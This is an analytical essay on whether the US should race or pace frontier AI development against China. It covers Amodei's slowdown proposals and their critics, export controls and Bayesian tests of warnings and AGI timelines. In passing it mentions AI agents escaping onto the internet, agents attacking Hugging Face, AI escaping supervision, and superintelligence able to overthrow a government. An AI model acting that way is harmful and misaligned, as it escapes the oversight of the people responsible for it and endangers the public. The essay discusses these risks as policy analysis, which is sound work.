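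Leavy is right that Amodei's approach fits badly with open weights, since any rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model would prevent them from publishing its weights. His other point depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If America slowed down by more than its lead and China didn't slow down at all, China would get to superintelligence first. But the delays Anthropic has accepted so far are tiny compared with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Delays that short wouldn't add much safety, but they wouldn't let China overtake America either.

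Other critics think the proposal protects the companies already in front. David Sacks, the White House adviser, portrayed the alarm as a political ploy for major players (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Coxon has said he acted alone, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis joined Amodei in supporting a coordinated slowdown.

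The details of the proposals are better evidence of motive than the fact that these rivals agree. Licensed audits and resident evaluators would burden a small company more than Anthropic, and this supports Sacks's argument. But a waiting period would most restrain the company with the best model and give its competitors time to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should generally be free to pass stricter rules, and that obeying the new law should not protect companies from being sued. A company that wanted the law to protect it would normally ask for the opposite on both points. The terms Anthropic's lobbyists accept in a final bill will be better evidence of its motives than an essay.

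Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but doesn't think the industry should design its own oversight. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines, whereas a company can send away evaluators it has invited in. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. Karpf expects the relationship to resemble the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the energy company's fraud.

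In November Amodei partly answered this objection by proposing that the law require embedded evaluators and let the government block dangerous training and releases. Evaluators could then report to someone with real power. But the difference in pay would remain, and Congress would have to pass the law. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Congress as divided and inactive, and thinks major safety legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before a serious incident. The White House does not oppose the whole plan. Amodei notes that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry.

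Karpf also observed in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's planned stock-market launch. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called on laboratories to slow down or pause in June, days after reportedly filing for the launch. This timing is a reason to check Anthropic's claims against other evidence, such as the employees' letter, which came from several competing companies.

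### Beijing's reply and the state of the talks

China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, then interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, complained that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models in the meantime. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

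The charge has also been made outside Chinese propaganda. In June, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* made a similar complaint about an earlier essay, in which Amodei described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies separated from autocracies by export controls. The September essay goes further, since its third step is an agreement with China. But it also calls for Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad.

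The US and Chinese governments are talking, but about less than Amodei wants. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote. In November Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "joint guardrails". Neither government has announced any limit on how fast its companies may advance. A hotline is still a sensible place to start, because it requires little trust. If a group of agents escaped onto the internet, both countries would want to know quickly, and either could report it without revealing how its models work.

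### Whether pacing and export controls fit together

Export controls can make it possible for America to slow down and still be first. Suppose that at normal speed America would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 33. If America takes an extra year, it will still be first as long as controls slow Chinese progress by a little over 8 per cent. If it takes two extra years, they have to slow it by more than 31 per cent. An American slowdown might itself slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies learn from American models. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

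So Amodei isn't contradicting himself when he asks for both. If China will never agree to slow down, controls are one of the few ways for America to gain a year without losing its lead.

Seeking a lead could make it harder for Amodei to get the agreement he also wants from China. In a trust game, a country holds back only if it thinks its rival will too. A Chinese official reading Amodei's essays could believe that American companies would slow down. But the official could also read *2028*, in which Anthropic describes a "window of opportunity to lock in that lead", and conclude that America wants a slowdown that leaves China permanently behind. Bauschard asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and sees a contradiction between seeking it and warning that AI could escape human control.

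Countries can restrict trade with a rival and still make agreements with it. The United States and its allies limited technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the superpowers' arms treaty negotiations. But by then the Soviet Union had roughly as many missiles as America, and the export limits did not threaten that balance. China, by contrast, is behind in computing power, the resource that an agreement on AI would probably limit. An equal slowdown would keep it behind, and tighter export controls would put it further behind while the talks continued.

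China might accept an unequal deal if its leaders feared losing control of AI as much as Amodei does, because the deal would make them safer even if they didn't catch up. The warning in *Qiushi* suggests that some of them are at least thinking about that risk. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that international restraint will likely be much harder than domestic regulation, but notes that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have made enormous efforts before when they wanted something enough.

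The most important question is whether China could do anything to get the export controls relaxed. Amodei wants America to pursue coordination "while also holding the line on export controls", and doesn't say what China would receive in return for slowing down. Lifland would try to slow China down only after serious negotiations had failed. Washington could also keep its present controls, postpone new ones, and announce which inspections and limits would lead it to sell more chips. America would keep its lead during the talks, and China would have something to gain from them. If Beijing refused such an offer, advocates of racing would have much better evidence than they have now that China will not stop.

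## What evidence should support or defeat a time-pressure claim

Each premise of the racing argument needs its own test, and a test is most useful if people can run it before they have to decide how fast to go. If Washington offered Beijing a specific deal on chips and inspections, for example, China's answer would help show whether the rival will stop. It wouldn't show whether a lead is worth having or whether racing is safe.

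### A test for each premise

| Premise | What would support it | What would defeat it | Can people observe this before deciding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The danger is real and dated | AI reaches milestones when forecasters said it would, on measures they chose beforehand | The date passes without the milestone, or progress flattens | Partly: trends are visible, but the danger itself may not be |
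| 2. The danger ends if we get through the period | Defences become cheaper and quicker than attacks, field after field | New ways to cause a catastrophe appear as fast as defences | Mostly not, beyond early signs |
| 3. Speed shortens the period or wins a lead | The gap to the rival widens after the leader speeds up | The rival catches up after the same number of months each time | Yes, after each new generation of models |
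| 4. The lead is decisive, or its holder can spend it on safety | Leaders hold back finished models to make them safer and keep their place; military exercises find no answer to the leader's AI | Leaders release at once, or cheap countermeasures preserve nuclear deterrence | Partly: conduct is visible, but exercises are a poor guide to war |
| 5. The rival is close and will not stop | It pools its chips in a secret project, or rejects a fair offer that both sides could verify | It accepts inspections and limits, or falls further behind | Yes, if someone looks and someone makes the offer |
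| 6. Racing does not create a greater danger | Safety tests stay as long and catch as many faults while development speeds up | Tests get shorter, AI escapes supervision, or rivals prepare sabotage | Partly: small failures come first, but the worst one may come without notice |

The claim that speed wins a lead is probably the easiest of these to check. American laboratories release stronger models several times a year, and analysts can count the months until a Chinese model matches each one. If the delay stays at about six months no matter how fast the American laboratories go, their speed isn't gaining them anything over China.

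The claim that the danger will end is the hardest to support with evidence, because risk would have to stay low for many centuries and nobody can observe that in advance. Anyone who wants to hurry for this reason is relying almost entirely on theory. The theory may be right, but it is a poor basis for accepting a risk people can already see, such as OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face.

No one can test an undated claim such as Mark Zuckerberg's. If American companies still led in 2030, he could say that haste had worked, and if China had overtaken them, he could say that America had been too slow. A claim that fits every outcome should carry little weight in a decision this serious. Anthropic's *2028* makes a more testable claim, because it would be wrong if America left its controls unchanged and China were still well behind at the end of 2028.

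### How much a warning is worth

Most people can't make these observations themselves, and have to rely on warnings from officials, companies and experts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a warning should move them:

P(real | warning) = P(warning | real) × P(real) / P(warning)

Suppose a window has a 10 per cent chance of being real before we consider any expert warning. In 1,000 such cases, 100 windows are real and 900 are not. If experts warn of 80 per cent of the real windows, they give 80 correct warnings. The value of a warning then depends on how often the same experts also warn of windows that are not real.

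| Who gives the warning | Share of unreal windows they warn about | False warnings | Chance that the window is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with nothing to gain or lose | 40% | 360 | 18% |
| Someone who gains by warning | 70% | 630 | 11% |
| Someone who pays a price for warning | 10% | 90 | 47% |

These percentages are invented, and we don't know how often real speakers raise false alarms. Still, the example shows why motives matter even when nobody is lying. An air force that gets money whenever it reports a threat will report more threats, including ones it sincerely believes in. Its warning is nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't count against the danger, since it still raises the probability slightly, from 10 to 11 per cent.

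Warnings that put the speaker at a disadvantage are rarer and should persuade people more. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's private record of how fast its models had been improving, although this showed competitors where OpenAI stood (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). That disadvantage is a reason to trust that he wasn't simply advertising, but it isn't decisive, because an AI company also benefits from appearing to advance quickly.

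Several warnings count for more than one only if the speakers have separate evidence. Two independent warnings from neutral people would raise the chance to 31 per cent, but it would stay at 18 per cent if the second person had merely read the first one's report.

If neutral experts have looked for the window and given no warning, that is evidence too. In this example, it lowers the chance that the window is real from 10 per cent to a little under 4. The chance doesn't fall to zero because the experts miss one real window in five.

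### The record of past warnings

The 10 per cent needs evidence behind it, and one obvious source is how earlier warnings turned out. Besides the predictions about 1954, the missile gap and the window of vulnerability, *Are you really in a race?* describes a "bomber gap". From 1954 to 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had or would soon have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and produced only 93 in total.

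Suppose all four of these warnings were false, though that judges the 1954 warning a little too harshly. If half of all such warnings were true, four in a row would be false about one time in 16. If only a tenth were true, it would happen about two times in three. The record therefore favours the lower rate by roughly ten to one, but the details of the cases make this evidence weaker than that ratio suggests.

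Four cases are a very small sample, and these four are not independent. They concern the same two countries, and Paul Nitze was behind two of them. The list also comes from an author who was looking for mistaken races, and someone looking for justified alarms would have compiled a different one. The same author mentions in passing that intelligence about the naval race before the First World War may have been correct.

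A warning may also look false because people acted on it, as defenders of the 1950 build-up argue. Sometimes a real danger passes by luck. John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and even. If he was right, peace had at best a two-in-three chance, and a record showing only that no war occurred that year leaves out most of the danger.

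Cuba doesn't vindicate the missile-gap warning, however, because the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles. The alarm may even have contributed to the crisis. In October 1961 an American official announced that Washington knew there was no gap, four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn his ultimatum over Germany. The Soviets took this as a deliberate humiliation and answered with nuclear tests, including the largest in history, according to *Are you really in a race?*

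The record of past warnings also suffers from survivorship bias, which matters most for existential risk. If humanity had died out during an earlier window of danger, nobody would be left to compile the record, so every surviving civilisation finds no extinction in its past, whatever the true odds were. This weakens the record as evidence against warnings of extinction. It hardly affects claims that a rival is about to pull ahead, since people usually live through that and write about it.

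With these faults, the record supports a low starting probability but no particular figure. Choosing 10 per cent rather than 5 or 25 is a matter of judgement.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

Intelligence services also miss real dangers. On 1 July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. The CIA still gave mid-1953 in a memorandum of 20 September, although American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the test more than two weeks before. Some Americans had expected the Soviets to need a decade.

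One reason for the mistake was that the Soviets didn't have to discover everything for themselves. They caught up within four years of the war, which *Are you really in a race?* attributes to spying on the Manhattan Project. Anyone who forecasts a rival's AI from its own chips and researchers could make the same mistake, because AI companies protect their models poorly and the rival might steal them.

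People who demand a high standard of evidence for warnings will sometimes dismiss one that turns out to be right. But even an accurate warning in 1947 of the 1949 Soviet bomb test would not have made racing useful. America already had the bomb, and building more of them faster would not have stopped the Soviet programme. Earlier notice could have helped diplomats to negotiate and planners to prepare Europe's defences, but it could also have strengthened the people who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. The surprise did harm too, because within eight months Nitze's group responded with NSC-68, which gave a new date to fear.

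### Whether AGI is near

The claim that AGI is near is now a much better window claim, because some people who make it give dates and publish their evidence. Much of the recent argument concerns the data that Pachocki released on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each small piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure on average as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

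OpenAI tested 13 models on the same unseen sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the results for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

The size of the break depends on how one fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times. It also reports that two general indexes of AI ability, METR's own and Epoch AI's, show no break at that point. Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, it reports, but less clearly. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output to work through a problem, so scores can rise while the loss barely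 moves, or barely move while the loss falls.

Loss is an incomplete guide to capability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. Most of the improvement came from later stages of training that loss doesn't measure. The same post mentions Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which its author doubts. A steeper fall in loss is good evidence that something at OpenAI changed, but nobody knows what level of loss corresponds to AGI.

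The break may also have a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that solving old problems let the company apply a backlog of ideas and spare computing power all at once. If so, the fall should slow once the backlog is gone. If AI is now speeding up its own development, the fall should continue or steepen. OpenAI could settle much of this during 2027 by continuing to publish.

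In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies slow down substantially. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than trade it for a team of the best humans in the world. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

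Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is another METR estimate, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice the historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That result depends heavily on the 80 per cent guess. If AI were responsible for only 20 per cent of a doubling, a similar calculation would give about 1.15.

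The share may be lower. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI sped up once in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and that Anthropic sped up once, by about the same amount, in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for the earlier jump, because AI agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. The acceleration appears on three of four measures. The exception is a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

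Lifland and colleagues extrapolate in several ways and get dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Most of these methods depend on evidence about the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. Their record also shows how unstable such forecasts are. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little change and somewhat more confidence. Three months later came a speed-up that even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance. A surprise that large should reduce confidence in the model, but it is not necessarily a reason to expect later dates, because all three revisions were towards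 earlier ones.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that he doubts the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep improving itself enormously with a fixed supply of chips, because he thinks the evidence for such a long feedback loop is too weak. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the same chance above 50 per cent. These estimates are not very far apart. By Bayes' rule, evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming by then as if it isn't would raise Erdil's estimate from 20 per cent to 50.

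In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI will transform society, but they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology improves, and so to set the pace of that transformation. If they are right, AGI could arrive in a laboratory in 2027 without giving anyone a decisive advantage that year. They want society to become more resilient, which is useful whenever AGI comes.

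AGI within two or three years is therefore a serious possibility, and one can no longer dismiss it by pointing to old false alarms. Even Erdil's figure is high enough to justify a great deal of preparation.

### Why a short wait does not favour racing

Evidence supports a conclusion only if we would be more likely to see it when the conclusion is true than when it is false. If AGI were close, we would expect a steep fall in OpenAI's loss equally whether racing would help or be a disaster, so we can't use the fall to tell which is true.

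Many of the people most convinced that time is short reach the opposite conclusion to Scott Bessent's. Lifland and colleagues want a pause because companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher and China could probably steal the method for training one. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep them secret. Otherwise, China could take the system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American developers could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw the explosion going wrong.

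Advocates of racing can fairly reply that a lead will matter more once AI automates research. But that doesn't show that racing would widen the lead or that the leader would stay in control.

Suppose new evidence raises the chance that AGI is near from 30 per cent to 80, and that if AGI is near, there is a 20 per cent chance that racing would do more good than harm. The chance that AGI is near and racing would help then rises from 6 per cent to 16. Even certainty that AGI is near would raise it only to 20 per cent. To raise it further, advocates of racing need evidence about China, security and what developers do with a lead.

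### The costs of the two errors

A government can err by hurrying because of a window that isn't real, or by waiting when the window is real. To choose between hurrying and waiting, it has to consider how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely.

Suppose that racing adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, whether or not the window is real. It also cuts the chance of a rival's decisive victory by 20 points, but only if the window is real. If a catastrophe has a harm of 100 and a rival's victory has a harm of b, racing adds 3 to the expected harm from catastrophe. Its expected benefit is 0.2 × b multiplied by the chance that the window is real, so racing is worthwhile if that product is larger than 3.

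After a warning from a neutral speaker, the chance is 18 per cent, and racing is justified only if b, the badness of losing to the rival, is above 83, which is nearly as bad as the catastrophe. The threshold rises to 133 if the speaker gains by giving the warning and falls to 32 if the speaker loses by it. If the catastrophe is human extinction, a self-interested warning could justify racing only for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be worse than everybody dying.

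A supporter of racing could reasonably dispute the assumption that haste adds 3 points. If it adds only 1, the three thresholds fall to about 28, 44 and 11. Much of the disagreement between careful people on the two sides is probably about this figure, which nobody has measured.

If a rival's victory would be as permanent as Leopold Aschenbrenner fears, hurrying later could not correct a mistaken decision to wait. A mistaken decision to hurry may be equally hard to correct. *Are you really in a race?* reports that Albert Einstein and Daniel Ellsberg both came to regard their part in a mistaken race as the greatest mistake of their lives, but by then the weapons existed. A false alarm can also provoke the rival into a race it had not planned to run.

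The Soviet nuclear test shows that waiting through a real window isn't always disastrous. America lost its nuclear monopoly four years earlier than expected, and the consequences were serious, but the Soviet bomb didn't allow Moscow to dominate the United States. The harm from waiting depends on whether the lead is decisive, so James Fearon's doubts about defeating nuclear deterrence are very important to this comparison.

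### Steps that people can undo

Governments can take steps that keep both racing and standing still possible while they look for better evidence.

If a rival's victory would be exactly as bad as the catastrophe, then with the same neutral warning, racing at once has an expected value of 0.6 on the same scale, and never racing has a value of 0. Suppose the government can find out within three months whether the window is real, and the delay would waste a tenth of the benefit of racing. It would then race only in the 18 per cent of cases where racing helps and would gain 15 in each, for an average of 2.7, which is more than four times the expected value of racing at once.

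In this example, investigating first remains better unless the delay would waste more than about two thirds of the benefit. After a costly warning, when the window is 47 per cent likely to be real, investigating first is better only if the delay would waste less than 17 per cent of the benefit, because stronger evidence leaves less reason to wait for more. The calculation also assumes that an investigation would give the right answer in time. If an intelligence explosion took a few weeks, or the rival could hide its work completely, there might be nothing to learn before the decision.

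The best steps of this kind are useful whether or not the window is real. Better security protects a lead if there is a race, and keeps dangerous models from criminals either way. Outside evaluators, an accurate count of China's chips, and spare electricity for data centres all leave a government better informed or better able to speed up later, and none requires dropping a safety test. But publishing a model's weights, bombing a data centre or launching an AI that nobody can switch off can't be undone if new evidence shows it was a mistake.

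Some steps are reversible only in theory. A large project acquires staff, contractors and new purposes, and its leaders find reasons to continue. A pause can also become permanent, as Nick Bostrom warns. Governments can guard against both by setting the conditions for ending a project or a pause in advance, when they know less about which decision will be convenient.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes one example, OpenAI's proposal that each laboratory adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. The speed of development would then depend on the progress of safety work, and no one would have to agree on when AGI will arrive.

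Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that a limit on loss would leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, ability rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If leading companies' models behave the same way, which is far from certain, a cap on loss alone would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies would also have a strong reason to put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover.

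Limits based on ability would avoid that problem, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. It therefore makes sense to use several measures and to slow down when any one passes its limit.

The same method could govern a decision to speed up. Washington could state that it will accelerate if inspectors or intelligence agencies find that China has pooled a given share of its chips in one project, or if Beijing has rejected a specified offer by a certain date. Chinese officials would then know what to avoid. The commitment should lapse after a year unless new evidence justifies renewing it. Under this rule, the leaders of the Manhattan Project would have had to justify the project again after learning that Germany had no bomb.
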